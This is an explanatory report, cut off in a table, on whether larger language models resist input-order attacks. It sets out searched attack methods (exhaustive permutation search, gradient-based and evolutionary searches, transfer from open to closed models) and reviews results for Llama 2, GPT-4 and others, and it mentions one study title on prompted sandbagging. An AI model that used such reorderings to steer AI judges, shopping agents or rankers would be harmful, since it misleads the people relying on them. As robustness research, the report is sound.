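# Do larger language models resist input-order attacks better?

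## What is an input-order attack, and what does it mean for a model to be larger?

An input-order attack rearranges the items in a large language model's input, without changing their wording, so that the model answers worse or gives the answer an attacker wants. A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, one fragment at a time, what should follow its input, called the prompt. The items may be answer options, worked examples, documents, or candidates for the model to compare.

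Zong, Yu and colleagues (2024) give an example from a collection of science exam questions in *Fool Your (Vision and) Language Model with Embarrassingly Simple Permutations*. A physicist wants to find the speed at which a car can jump over a ramp. He runs three trials and raises the speed by 20 miles per hour in the second and third. What is he investigating when he changes the speed? The options were A, the control; B, the hypothesis statement; C, the dependent (responding) variable; and D, the independent (manipulated) variable. A model from Llama, Meta's family of openly released models, correctly chose D. When the researchers swapped C and D, the model chose C, which was now the correct answer. They then returned to the original order and swapped only A and B. The correct answer was still D, but the model chose A, which was now the hypothesis statement.

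A permutation is one ordering of a set of items. A set of k items has k! permutations (k × (k − 1) × … × 1), which is 24 for four options, 120 for five and about 3.6 million for ten. The number grows faster for tables, because both rows and columns can be reordered. *The Power of Order* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counts about 1.6 billion arrangements for a table with eight data rows and eight columns, and about 130 billion for one with nine of each.

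Two different faults can make a model's answer depend on input order. Position bias is a systematic preference for, or neglect of, items in a given position, regardless of their content. Order instability is the share of cases in which the answer changes, in whatever direction, when the items change places. A model can have both. In an example from *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026), a four-option question is asked four times, with the options rotated by one place each time, and a model that always answers A picks four different options. A model can also be unstable without having position bias overall. Suppose it compares two pairs of essays, each in both orders, and picks whichever essay comes first in one pair and whichever comes second in the other. Its verdict on both pairs changes with the order, but first and second place win equally often, so there is no overall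 position bias. *Teacher-Student Training for Debiasing* (Liusie, Fathullah and Gales, 2024) makes the general point that a model wholly insensitive to order has no position bias, while a model without position bias may still be sensitive to order.

### When order should not matter

Most order in language carries meaning, so a useful model cannot ignore it. *Set-LLM* (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025) therefore describes many prompts as text that contains sets. Its example asks for the capital of France and offers Budapest, Paris, Heidelberg and Zurich. The model has to take account of word order in the question and within each option, but the order of the four cities should not affect its answer.

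Cheng, Zhang and Qiu (2026), in *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, define which reorderings make a fair test. They write the input as (P, E₁, …, Eₙ, S), where P is a fixed opening, S is a fixed ending, and the E's are complete units that can trade places. A reordering counts only if the expected answer stays the same and each unit moves whole. A demonstration (a worked example in the prompt that shows the model the task) must move with its solution, and a picture with its text.

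Documents supplied as evidence and candidates to be ranked usually meet this condition. *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (2026) treats the candidates' being an unordered set as a basic assumption of recommendation. Sometimes the prompt explicitly calls the items a set. In *On the Brittleness of LLMs* (2025), one question asks whether "the set (Hearts, Clubs, Spades)" contains the letters "East", and another swaps the last two suits. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model answered only the first version correctly.

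In other inputs, the order is part of the content. Rearranging the scenes of a story or the steps of a recipe changes the story or the recipe. A question can also make order matter where it otherwise wouldn't, for example by asking for the first row of a table. Dong and colleagues removed such questions before their tests. They searched for words like "first", "last" and "top", checked the hits by hand, and found that these questions made up 3.0% of one collection, 0.6% of another and none of a third. Exam options such as "all of the above" or "both A and B" cause the same problem because they refer to other options by position.

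Search results are harder to classify because search engines sort pages by estimated relevance, so a model that gives the top page more weight may be using real information. The same is true of products sorted by customer rating. The preference is a weakness only if the order was arbitrary or the model had been told to ignore it.

### Who controls the order

The party who would gain from a favourable position often cannot choose it. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026), which studies AI agents that shop on a customer's behalf, separates control over a listing's text from control over its position. A seller writes the listing and can add a line such as "Only a few left in stock," but the platform decides which product the agent sees first. A seller who wants a better position must get it from the platform, and the platform can favour its own goods without changing anyone's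 text.

In some markets, sellers can influence the order in which a model sees their offers. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a simulated market in which AI assistants receive proposals from competing businesses. If an assistant favours the first proposal to arrive, a business can gain by replying faster, and businesses can end up competing more on response time and less on price and quality. Job applicants can similarly improve their position by applying early if the screening software lists files in order of arrival, but not if it sorts them by surname or shuffles them.

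A web page's author has at most indirect control over input order. When a model answers from retrieved pages, the retrieval system chooses the pages and usually their order. The author can rewrite a page so that it ranks higher, but any gain then combines the effects of the new wording and the new position.

Models also act as judges. Egressy and Stühmer note that models are used to score other models' output, label text for new training collections, and choose between lines of reasoning. Whoever runs the comparison, rather than someone who submits an entry, usually sets the order in which the judge reads the entries. A developer may run the comparison to test its own model against a rival's.

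An attacker who writes the whole prompt has the most control. *PEARL* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) considers a malicious user who reorders the demonstrations to draw a bad response from a provider's model. The provider would find this hard to detect because every demonstration is genuine and unaltered. Such a user could also do plenty of damage by changing the prompt's wording, so reordering is a concern mainly because it is hard to detect. The attack is perhaps more realistic when a third party supplies ready-made examples for other people's prompts.

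### Blind and searched attacks

A blind order attack uses a known position bias without querying the model. For instance, an attacker who learns that a model tends to favour the first item in a list arranges to be first. This takes no skill and works on prompts the attacker never sees, but the attacker must know the bias of the model in use. *Advertising to Agents* (2026), which examines how agents choose between software tools, reports that some models favour the first slot and one favours the second. If the operator switches models, a position that helped the attacker may become a disadvantage. A blind attacker also can't exploit a model whose biases cancel out, like the essay judge above.

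A searched order attack tries orderings until one works. Zong and colleagues go through the permutations of the answer options and stop at the first one that produces a wrong answer. With four options, the search takes at most 24 attempts. Chen and colleagues consider two attackers. One has unlimited attempts, so it tries every ordering of the demonstrations and keeps the worst. The other has few attempts and trains a small separate network to propose a damaging order directly.

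Long lists and tables need a more sophisticated method. The main one used by Dong and colleagues requires access to the model's internal parameters. It starts with a grid of weights that set how much of each row goes in each position, so the initial "ordering" is a blend of many. The method then adjusts the weights step by step to make the correct answer less probable. A penalty pushes the blend towards a single ordering, and a last step rounds it to the nearest real one. If the parameters are unavailable, an attacker can query the model instead. Dong and colleagues also run an evolutionary search that keeps the most damaging orderings, recombines them and tries again, using 30 queries per question. For closed models, they also suggest searching on an open model and using the resulting order on the closed one.

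To carry out the searched attack, the attacker must be able to recognise success, which normally means knowing the right answer or having a particular wrong one in mind. Dong and colleagues describe a variant that needs neither, because it only pushes the response away from the original one. The attacker must also control where everyone else's items go. A seller who can move only one listing among ten products can choose from ten orderings, while the platform can choose from 3.6 million.

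### What "larger" can mean

"Scale", used alone, means the number of parameters in a model, which are the numbers adjusted during training. Many model names include this count. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has about eight billion parameters. People often use "scale" for three other quantities too.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For a model that uses all its parameters on every token (a fragment of text), a common estimate is six operations per parameter per training token. By this estimate, a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens takes slightly more compute (about 7 × 10²³ operations) than a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens (about 6 × 10²³).

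Capability is a model's score on one test or on an index that combines many. Better data or better methods can raise it without any change in size. It is also an awkward measure for studying input-order attacks if the tests are multiple-choice, because a model that loses marks to unfavorable orderings will then look less capable, which builds in some link between capability and resistance to reordering.

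Reasoning length is the number of tokens a model writes before its final answer. A thinking model is trained to write a long chain of reasoning first. The operator can often lengthen or shorten that chain without changing the model's parameters, so the same model can be "larger" in this sense in one use than in another.

Parameter count is ambiguous for mixture-of-experts models. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many parallel blocks, called experts, so its active parameter count is much smaller than its total. A mixture-of-experts model with 100 billion total parameters and 10 billion active ones is larger than a dense model of 30 billion by total count but smaller by active count.

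Models of the same size can also differ in how they were trained. A base model has learned only to continue text. An instruction-tuned model has been trained further on requests and suitable replies, and most people who use a chatbot are using one of these. Distillation trains a student model to reproduce the outputs of a teacher model, which is usually larger, and the student may behave in ways that its size alone would not predict. Dong and colleagues test four models with about eight billion parameters each: Llama-3.1-8B as a base model, its instruction-tuned version, a version distilled from the thinking model DeepSeek-R1, and a model tuned for questions about tables. They also test four instruction-tuned models from one generation of the Qwen family, ranging from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, which come much closer to varying only in size.

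Many developers of commercial models do not publish parameter counts, so researchers compare product tiers instead. Buecheler and colleagues pair a strong and a weak model from each of four providers, including GPT-4o with GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet with Claude Haiku. Only the Llama models have parameter counts in their names (70 billion and 8 billion), and the two models come from different releases (3.3 and 3.1).

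Whether larger models resist input-order attacks better depends on the attacker, the measure, and what else differs between the models. A model could stop favouring the first position, which would defeat a seller's blind attack, and still be vulnerable to a user who can try all 24 orderings. Reordering can also change an answer from one wrong option to another, which increases order instability without lowering accuracy. The strictest comparison uses two models of different sizes with the same training data, tuning and manner of answering. Both get the same prompts, with the same number of items, and face the same attacker with the same query budget. The comparison then tests whether the attack succeeds less often against the model with more parameters. Someone choosing between two released products has a looser question, because the products differ in many ways at once and the buyer only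 needs to know which one is less affected by input order.

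## How is vulnerability to reordering measured, and can the measure decide the answer?

Researchers measure sensitivity to order in several ways, and the choice of measure can determine whether a larger model looks more resistant than a smaller one. For most of these measures, a tester first shows a model N questions, each in several orderings, and records s(i, π) = 1 if the model answers question i correctly under ordering π, and 0 otherwise.

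### Accuracy by position and accuracy in the worst order

To find the fixed-position gap, the tester puts the correct item in position p on every question, calculates the accuracy A(p), and repeats this for the other positions:

gap = max A(p) − min A(p)

A large gap means that one position is reliably worse than another, so a blind attacker can exploit it. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures this gap on MMLU, a set of about 14,000 four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. They run the full set four times, with the correct answer always at A, then always at B, C and D. These runs cover only four of the 24 possible orderings of each question's options.

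The best score minus the worst can't be negative, so chance alone usually produces some gap. For a model with 90% accuracy and independent errors, that gap would be about half a percentage point on 14,000 questions and about four points on 250.

Random-order accuracy (R) and worst-order accuracy (W) use all the orderings tested:

R = average of s(i, π) over all questions and orderings

W = share of questions with s(i, π) = 1 under every ordering

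R is the score a user can expect if the items arrive shuffled. W is the score that remains if an attacker who knows the answers can try every ordering on every question. The absolute drop is R − W, and the relative drop is (R − W) / R.

An unchanged average is weak evidence about W. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) shuffled ten-option questions for three small models and found accuracy changes of −0.2, −0.65 and +0.1 percentage points, none statistically significant. Changes this small could occur if nearly all answers stayed the same, or if many changed and the gains and losses cancelled out.

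The measures can differ widely for the same model. In a hypothetical example, a model answers four-option questions correctly 95% of the time whatever the position of the correct option, so its fixed-position gap is zero and its random-order accuracy is 95%. If its errors are independent across the 24 orderings, the chance that it gets a question right in all of them is 0.95²⁴, so its worst-order accuracy is about 29%. If it always fails on the same 5% of questions, its worst-order accuracy is 95%. An attack that searches all 24 orderings would therefore lower accuracy from 95% to about 29% in the first case and have no effect in the second, even though the gap and the average are the same in both.

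Worst-order accuracy also depends on the number of orderings. With four orderings instead of 24, the model with independent errors would have a worst-order accuracy of 0.95⁴, or 81%. Chen and colleagues tested prompts with two to six demonstrations, which have between two and 720 orderings. Worst-order accuracy with six demonstrations therefore isn't comparable with worst-order accuracy with two, even for the same model.

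Some of the changes may have nothing to do with order. Many models generate text partly at random, so asking the same question 24 times in the same order can also produce an occasional error. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) checks for this in ten frontier models that rate the sentiment of short texts on a five-point scale. It uses McNemar's test, a test for paired data, to see whether ratings change more often after a reordering than after a rerun in the same order. Without such a baseline, a worst-order figure can include ordinary randomness.

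### Changed answers and first picks

Order instability compares the answers themselves, so it needs no answer key. With two orderings, the formula is:

instability = share of questions where answer(π₁) ≠ answer(π₂)

Testers compare the contents of the chosen options, not their letters. With more than two orderings, they can count a question as unstable if any ordering changes the answer, or they can average the rate of changed answers over pairs of orderings. The first figure is always at least as high as the second, and it usually rises as testers add orderings.

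For a pairwise judge, a model asked which of two candidates is better, the usual measure of position bias is the first-pick rate:

first-pick rate = verdicts for the candidate shown first / all verdicts

An unbiased judge that sees each pair in both orders and never declares a tie picks the candidate shown first 50% of the time. A very unstable judge, like the essay judge described earlier, can have the same rate. Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs this way. On 20 pairs it picks the candidate shown first both times, on another 20 it picks the one shown second both times, and on the remaining 60 it picks the same candidate in either order. It has picked the candidate shown first 40 + 0 + 60 = 100 times in 200 verdicts, or 50%, yet for 40 of the 100 pairs the winner depends on the order.

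Real judges show a similar pattern. *BayesJudge* (2026) estimates position bias for three models that compare machine-written summaries. Zero means no preference, and negative values mean a preference for the later summary. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored −0.11, close to zero, but its verdict depended on the order in 142 cases. It stuck with the first position in 38 of them and the second in 68, and followed neither pattern in the other 36. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored −2.35 and stuck with the second position in 794 of its 908 order-dependent cases. A blind attacker would do well against Claude Haiku 4.5 by being listed second. The same trick would gain much less against DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and the attacker would have to find out which pairs could be flipped.

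Evaluators often show every pair in both orders and average the results, a practice called counterbalancing. This makes the average score fairer, but *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) argues that it can hide a model's position bias. The study therefore separately reports "position-lock", which occurs when a model chooses the same position in both orders. Claude Sonnet 5 was locked on 3 of 18 items in one batch and 4 of 18 in another. With so few items, one changed item moves the rate by more than five percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

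*Judging the Judges*, by Shi, Ma and colleagues, distinguishes three quantities for its 15 judges. Repetition stability is agreement between repeated runs of the same prompt, position consistency is agreement between orders, and preference fairness concerns whether the inconsistent verdicts lean towards one position. Order instability is the share of pairs on which a judge is not position-consistent, so a judge that is consistent on 60% of pairs is unstable on 40%.

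### Attack success at a threshold

Some tasks have no single right answer, so the tester scores each response on a scale. Chen and colleagues used ROUGE-L, which measures how closely a response's wording matches a reference text. They write μᵢ for the average score on sample i over all orderings and ωᵢ for its score under the attacker's ordering. The attack success rate at a threshold δ is:

ASR(δ) = share of samples with (μᵢ − ωᵢ) / μᵢ ≥ δ

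A sample that scores 0.50 on average and 0.20 in the attacker's ordering has lost 60% of its score, so the attack succeeds at a threshold of δ = 50% but not at δ = 70%. At the 50% threshold, Chen and colleagues report success on more than half of the samples in one task and more than 80% in another. Both figures would fall with a higher threshold.

The formula behaves differently if answers are only right or wrong. A question that the model gets right in some orderings and wrong in others has a worst score of zero, so its relative loss is 100% and it counts as a successful attack at every threshold. A question that the model always gets wrong has μᵢ = 0, so the formula divides by zero. The tester must either count it as a failed attack or leave it out, and this choice affects weak models most.

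Suppose two models, one larger than the other, answer the same 100 questions under several input orderings. The smaller model always gets 40 right and 30 wrong, and on the other 30 it is right in two thirds of the orderings. The larger model always gets 66 right and 4 wrong, and on the other 30 it is right in four fifths of the orderings.

| Measure | Smaller model | Larger model | More resistant |
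|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-order accuracy | 40% | 66% | Larger |
| Absolute drop | 20 points | 24 points | Smaller |
| Relative drop | 33% | 27% | Larger |
| Attack success, all questions | 30% | 30% | Neither |
| Attack success, leaving out questions always missed | 43% | 31% | Larger |

All five rows describe the same answers, yet a paper could conclude that size makes models easier to exploit if it reported only the absolute drop, or harder to exploit if it reported only the relative drop.

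### Why higher accuracy shrinks some measures

The fewer errors a model makes, the smaller the largest possible gap between positions. If its average accuracy over four positions is R, the gap is largest when all the errors fall in one position, and it can't exceed 4 × (1 − R). That limit is 80 points at 80% accuracy, 20 points at 95% and 4 points at 99%. A model's gap can therefore shrink just because the model learns more answers.

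Worst-order accuracy also rises with ordinary accuracy. If errors were independent, raising accuracy from 95% to 99% would raise the share of questions answered correctly in all 24 orderings from 29% to 79%. This gain would come entirely from the model making fewer errors, since the errors would still be independent.

A model with 30% accuracy can lose at most 30 points, so its absolute drop can grow as it improves and shrink only later, when it is nearly always right. Models with similar near-chance scores can also behave very differently. On four-option questions, a model that guesses at random and one that always answers A both score 25% on average. The random guesser's accuracy doesn't vary systematically with the position of the correct answer, but the other model scores 100% when the correct answer is A and 0% when it isn't.

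Older measurements show that the same model is less stable on harder tests. In *Unveiling Selection Biases*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2024) reversed the order of the options and counted changed answers. Google's PaLM 2 changed 9% of its answers on OpenBookQA, a science test on which it scored about 85%, and 68% on MathQA, where it scored about 30%. MathQA offers more options, which may account for part of the difference. But Wei and colleagues also compared the 57 subjects of MMLU, whose questions all have four options, and found more changes in the harder subjects for PaLM 2, Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5. Since the same test is easier for a larger model, that model would probably change fewer answers even if it handled uncertain questions no better.

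Someone choosing a model can rely on the improvement, because fewer errors give an attacker fewer opportunities. But the improvement doesn't show that the larger model is less influenced by order when it is unsure. Testing that requires comparing the models at similar accuracy, for example by giving the larger one harder questions. This control is imperfect, because harder questions may also be longer or have more similar options.

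### When a test is too easy to show bias

Tamba (2026), in *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects*, tried to find the range of accuracy in which position bias is detectable. Tamba wrote a tool that asks each question in every possible ordering, and ran it on GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3. The study used questions from five MMLU subjects and made 24,000 calls to the models at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from their answers. If the calls were spread evenly, each model answered 50 questions per subject, each in 24 orderings.

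The tool uses a chi-squared test to check whether results differ between positions by more than chance would explain. It also reports Cramér's V, which rescales the chi-squared value to run from 0 (no association with position) to 1. Before seeing half of the data, Tamba published a digital fingerprint of the study's predictions so readers could later check that nobody had altered them.

The test could detect bias only where a model's basic accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. Above that range, there was too little variation. Below it, Tamba argues, the general burden of processing the question hid any effect specific to the subject. Within the range, lower-tier models showed a steady decline from A to D, while models in a narrow band of capability showed a dip at D. Tamba adds that every frontier model scores above the range on standard MMLU, so finding no bias there does not show that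 the models are unbiased, because the test cannot measure it.

The warning about easy tests is sound, and it follows from the arithmetic of the gap. The exact limits are less certain because they come from one author's tool and only 20 combinations of model and subject. The 24 answers to one question are also closely related, so 1,200 answers to 50 questions carry much less information than answers to 1,200 different questions.

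The upper limit must also depend on the size of the test. Suppose a model scores 99%, 98.5%, 98% and 96.5% with the correct answer in positions A to D. If the answers are independent, 300 answers per position give a chi-squared value of about 5.4, below the 7.8 needed for significance at the usual 5% level. With 14,000 answers per position, the same scores give a value of about 250, far above that threshold.

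Order effects can still be measured in at least one frontier model. Li and colleagues found a gap of 3.6 points for GPT-5.2 on the full MMLU collection when it answered without examples or reasoning, several times what chance would produce with that many questions. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports that frontier models routinely score above 90% on MMLU, which would leave some of them inside Tamba's range. The lower limit doesn't always hold either, since Wei and colleagues had already found a small Llama 2 model that chose A on 57% of questions while scoring under 40%.

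The problem extends well beyond MMLU. The EvalEval Coalition (2026) examined 60 tests that major developers use in their technical reports and rated 29 of them as highly or very highly saturated. The rating depends on how far apart the leading models' scores are relative to their measurement uncertainty. If a large model shows a near-zero gap on such a test and a small model shows a wide one, the contrast may reflect little more than their difference in accuracy.

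Testers can measure effects of reordering that are too small to change a model's answer. Liusie and colleagues average the probability that a model assigns to each option position and measure how far the averages are from an even split. This detects a shift from 99% to 80% confidence in the correct option, even though the answer is the same. In *Tampered ML* (2026), models try to tell an original machine-learning research design from a tampered version, and the paper measures their reported confidence and the length of their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 92% of the tampered designs despite having one of the most visible position biases. With accuracy held constant, several models were less confident and reasoned for longer when the original came second. An attacker gains nothing from these shifts unless the answer changes, but testers can use them to compare strong models on questions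 that the models nearly always get right.

### Preference for a label or for a slot

A model that keeps choosing option A may favor the letter or the top slot. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) gives an example with two versions of one small model, one of them compressed by storing its parameters less precisely to save memory. Asked which items would be most useful at home during a power failure, the full-precision version chose flashlights and extra batteries in all four orders shown. The compressed version always chose option A, so it was right only once. The study calls this a slot preference, but the top slot was always labeled A, so the example can't separate the two explanations. Li and colleagues' measurements can't separate them either, because the letters always run from A to D down the page.

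Wei and colleagues separated the two in 2024 by changing the labels and the lines independently. The following invented options show their three tests.

| Version | Line 1 | Line 2 | Line 3 | Line 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A. copper | B. iron | C. tin | D. zinc |
| Labels reversed | D. copper | C. iron | B. tin | A. zinc |
| Lines reversed with their labels | D. zinc | C. tin | B. iron | A. copper |
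| Contents reversed under fixed labels | A. zinc | B. tin | C. iron | D. copper |

A model biased toward the letter A picks copper in the original version, switches to zinc when the labels are reversed, and stays with copper when whole lines move. A model biased toward the top line also starts with copper, but it stays with copper when the labels are reversed and switches to zinc when whole lines move. Most studies shuffle options by reversing the contents under fixed labels, which makes both models switch.

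In 17 of 18 comparisons, the three commercial models in that study (PaLM 2, Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5) changed more answers when lines moved than when labels did. On MMLU, for instance, Gemini Pro changed 19% of its answers when the labels were reversed, 32% when the lines were reversed, and 36% when the contents moved under fixed labels. The Llama 2 models showed no consistent pattern.

More recent work also suggests that the bias depends mainly on the slot. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) showed three models the options of 400 legal exam questions without the questions themselves, and put the correct option in each of the four slots in turn. If a model ignored the options' content and chose slots at fixed rates, its accuracy for each slot would equal its rate of choosing that slot, so the four accuracies would add up to 1. In one case they added up to 1.427, so the model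 was getting some information from the wording as well as favouring certain slots. The study describes the bias as "positional first and token-dependent second", where the token is the letter that labels an option.

Yes-or-no questions pose a similar complication because the associations of the words "yes" and "no", as well as their order, can affect a model's answer. Huang (2026), in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, attributes models' apparent shifts on moral questions to these two influences rather than to changes in moral judgment.

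Removing the distinctive labels is one way to isolate the effect of position. *ABCD* (2026) gives every option the same kind of uninformative label and asks the model to write out its whole answer, which a separate program matches to the nearest option. Scores then varied less between orderings, with little loss of accuracy. The study also found that models can learn to prefer a label or position that holds the correct answer more often in the demonstrations.

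Whether a model prefers certain labels or certain positions matters to an attacker because it determines which results carry over to other settings. Shop listings, retrieved documents and job applications often have no letter labels, so a seller can't exploit a preference for the letter A there but may still benefit from a preference for the top slot. If larger models lose only their preference for certain labels, they will score better on shuffled exam questions but be no harder to exploit through the order of a product list.

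## Do larger models lose less when answer options are reordered?

Larger models usually get more questions right under every ordering of the options than smaller models from the same family. Part of that advantage comes from their higher accuracy to begin with, and an attacker who searches for a bad ordering can still remove a large share of a big model's score. The most complete evidence on the effect of size comes from models released in 2023. Most tests of current models are milder than a full search over orderings.

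### A search through every ordering

In a 2023 paper that appeared at a conference in 2024, Zong and colleagues attacked eleven text models, including Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They used five tests: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (school science), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), SocialIQA (everyday social situations) and MedMCQA (medical exams).

Their attack searched through orderings of the answer options, and a question counted as correct only if the model answered it correctly under every ordering. The researchers took the option letter that the model rated most probable as the first token of its reply, instead of having it write out an answer. Nothing in this procedure is random, so a changed answer is an effect of the new order.

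The first two rows below are their results for Llama 2 on MMLU, and the other three follow from their figures.

| Llama 2 on MMLU | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, original order | 40.91% | 52.22% | 64.68% |
| Accuracy under attack | 6.17% | 18.33% | 33.16% |
| Absolute drop | 34.7 points | 33.9 points | 31.5 points |
| Relative drop | 85% | 65% | 49% |
| Fixed-position gap | 29.3 points | 22.9 points | 5.0 points |

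A tenfold increase in parameters barely changes the absolute drop. The relative drop falls steadily because larger models start with more correct answers. The fixed-position gap nearly disappears, but an attacker who searches over option orders still halves the 70B model's score. Measuring only the gap would therefore miss most of the model's vulnerability.

Zong and colleagues point out that the attack often pushes accuracy below random guessing, which would score 25% on MMLU. This comparison is a little unfair, because a model that guessed afresh under each ordering would almost never be right in all 24 and would score close to zero under this attack.

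The gap shrinks from the 7B model to the 13B model, but the bias reverses. The 7B model scored 60.0% when the correct answer was always at A and 30.7% when it was always at C, while the 13B model scored 36.2% at A and 59.1% at C. A blind attacker who had learned to keep the correct answer away from A would have lowered the 7B model's score and raised the 13B model's. The 70B model's scores across the four answer positions ranged only from 62.4% to 67.5%, so a blind attacker could achieve very little by moving the correct answer.

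Zong and colleagues also counted how many orderings the search needed on ARC-Challenge. For questions that the model got right in the original order, the average was 8.0 for the 7B model, 12.2 for the 13B model and 17.2 for the 70B model. They conclude that stronger models take more attempts to break, but this may be only because fewer of their questions can be broken at all. If the averages count a question that never breaks as 24 attempts, the questions that did break took a similar number of attempts on all three models (about 4.7, 5.8 and 4.8 respectively).

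Adding demonstrations to the prompt helped the largest model most. With demonstrations, the attack lowered MMLU accuracy by 34.6 points for the 7B model, 33.7 for the 13B model and 27.6 for the 70B model. Demonstrations raised the 70B model's accuracy under attack from 33.2% to 41.3%.

### How the gap can close while the attack still works

A small gap can result from opposite leanings that cancel out across questions, as with the essay judge described earlier. A milder test by Zong and colleagues helps check for this. It rotates the options so that the correct answer appears once in each slot, and counts a question as correct only if the model gets it right in all four rotations. The 70B model scored 48.2%, 16.5 points below its accuracy in the original order. Putting every correct answer in the single worst slot had lowered its accuracy by only about two points, so its bad slots seem to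 differ from question to question.

The full search lowered the 70B model's accuracy further, from 48.2% to 33.2%. The correct answer's position cannot explain this second drop, because on each newly failed question the model had already picked the correct answer in every slot during the rotations. The failing ordering differed from one where the model had succeeded only in the order of the wrong options. That order alone therefore changed the answer on at least 15% of MMLU questions for the 70B model, 17% for the 13B model and 21% for the 7B model.

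Those three figures understate the differences between the models because the 7B model had got fewer questions right in every rotation. The additional orderings removed 77% of those questions for the 7B model, compared with 49% for the 13B model and 31% for the 70B model. Size reduced this weakness, but much less than it reduced the gap.

More recent models also change their answers when only implausible options are reordered. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) used questions with 20 options, of which three were plausible candidates. When the models judged the options one at a time, they gave the other 17 almost no probability. Shuffling all 20 options changed 17.8% of Qwen3-8B's answers. Shuffling only the three candidates among their own positions changed 14.0%, and shuffling only the 17 implausible options changed 15.3%. For Gemma 4 12B, the figures were 11.0%, 7.2% and 6.0%. When only the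 implausible options were shuffled, the candidates kept their positions and letters, so a preference for particular positions or letters could not have changed the answers.

An attacker who cannot move the correct option may still be able to change the model's answer by reordering the other options.

Reordering still lowers accuracy when there are only two options. Zong and colleagues repeated the MMLU attack with one correct and one wrong option, so the attacker could only swap the two. Accuracy fell from 63.3% to 20.3% for the 7B model, from 71.1% to 31.9% for the 13B model, and from 75.2% to 45.9% for the 70B model. If a model is right before the swap and wrong after it, it chose the same position both times. The 70B model did this on at least 29% of the questions.

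Average bias and changed answers may also have different causes. *Bits or permutations?* reports that, across 41 model checkpoints and 12 tests, the share of changed answers varied with accuracy and uncertainty, while how unevenly a model chose letters varied with its prior preference for certain letters. Training could remove that preference without making the model surer of its answers, which would produce roughly the pattern in the Llama 2 table.

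### The trend depends on the test

MMLU shows the smallest absolute improvement. On the other tests with a usable result at all three sizes, the Llama 2 models' accuracy changed as follows from the original order to the order under attack.

| Test | Options | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 2 | 61.8% → 8.2% | 67.2% → 38.3% | 76.4% → 56.2% |
| SocialIQA | 3 | 52.0% → 15.7% | 61.2% → 34.1% | 71.6% → 49.9% |
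| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 47.0% → 8.0% | 61.8% → 21.6% | 80.0% → 51.5% |

BoolQ has the steepest trend. The drop shrinks from 53.6 points to 28.9 and then 20.2, mostly between 7B and 13B. The smallest model is right in both orders less often than the 25% expected from independent random guesses. It mostly kept choosing the same answer position. On SocialIQA the drop shrinks more evenly, from 36.3 points to 27.1 and then 21.8. On ARC-Challenge it rises slightly, from 39.1 points to 40.2, before falling to 28.5.

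The number of options explains some of this, because the attacker has two orderings to try on BoolQ, six on SocialIQA and 24 on ARC-Challenge. But it can't explain the difference between ARC-Challenge and MMLU, because both have four options. The 70B model scored 80.0% on ARC-Challenge and 64.7% on MMLU, so it was probably unsure about more of the MMLU questions.

The same unevenness appears in models that take pictures as well as text. Between the 7B and 13B versions of LLaVA-1.5, an open model of this kind, the drop fell from 42.2 to 13.9 points on the MMBench test, but only from 46.7 to 42.6 on SEED-Bench. For the two sizes of InstructBLIP, it stayed at about 22.5 points on the A-OKVQA test. Zong and colleagues say that scaling up "generally" improves resilience within a family, but these results show that the improvement can be small or absent. Cheng and colleagues cite Zong and colleagues'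 result as one reason for testing compact models in 2026.

*Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2023), a second early study, compared two OpenAI models, the older InstructGPT and the newer GPT-4, chosen to represent different sizes. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's parameter count, so the comparison is better read as one of capability. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka used the correct answers to find the best and worst ordering of the options for each question.

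| Test | InstructGPT, usual order | Loss in worst order | GPT-4, usual order | Loss in worst order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical deduction | 64.0% | 39.4 points | 92.3% | 8.1 points |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.3% | 24.0 points | 84.3% | 12.6 points |
| Professional law | 48.6% | 24.9 points | 66.1% | 12.7 points |
| School chemistry | 44.8% | 28.5 points | 71.9% | 23.6 points |
| Abstract algebra | 33.0% | 31.0 points | 57.0% | 30.0 points |

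GPT-4 lost less accuracy than InstructGPT on every test, but the gap ranged from 31 points on logical deduction to one point on abstract algebra. In algebra, the worst order lowered GPT-4 from 57% to 27% and InstructGPT from 33% to 2%, so InstructGPT could hardly have lost more.

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka found that the gap between a model's best-order and worst-order accuracy closely tracked its error rate. They suggest that a model is vulnerable when it is uncertain between its top two or three choices, and that the order of the options then decides its answer. More than 60% of the questions on which GPT-4's answer depended on order were also order-dependent for InstructGPT. Many of the vulnerable questions had two options with similar meanings, such as "overpriced" and "expensive". The overlap suggests that the stronger model mainly resolves some of the questions on which the weaker one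 was uncertain, and remains vulnerable on the rest. It would also help an attacker who searches on a weak model and uses the results against a strong one, although a question that is vulnerable in both models may not fail under the same ordering.

### Fixed-position gaps in current models

Li and colleagues compare the widest range of model sizes of any recent study, from 1.7 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters. The figures below are for models that answered MMLU directly, without reasoning first. The prompts contained either no demonstrations or five.

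| Model | Gap, no demonstrations | Gap, five demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 points | 56.9 points |
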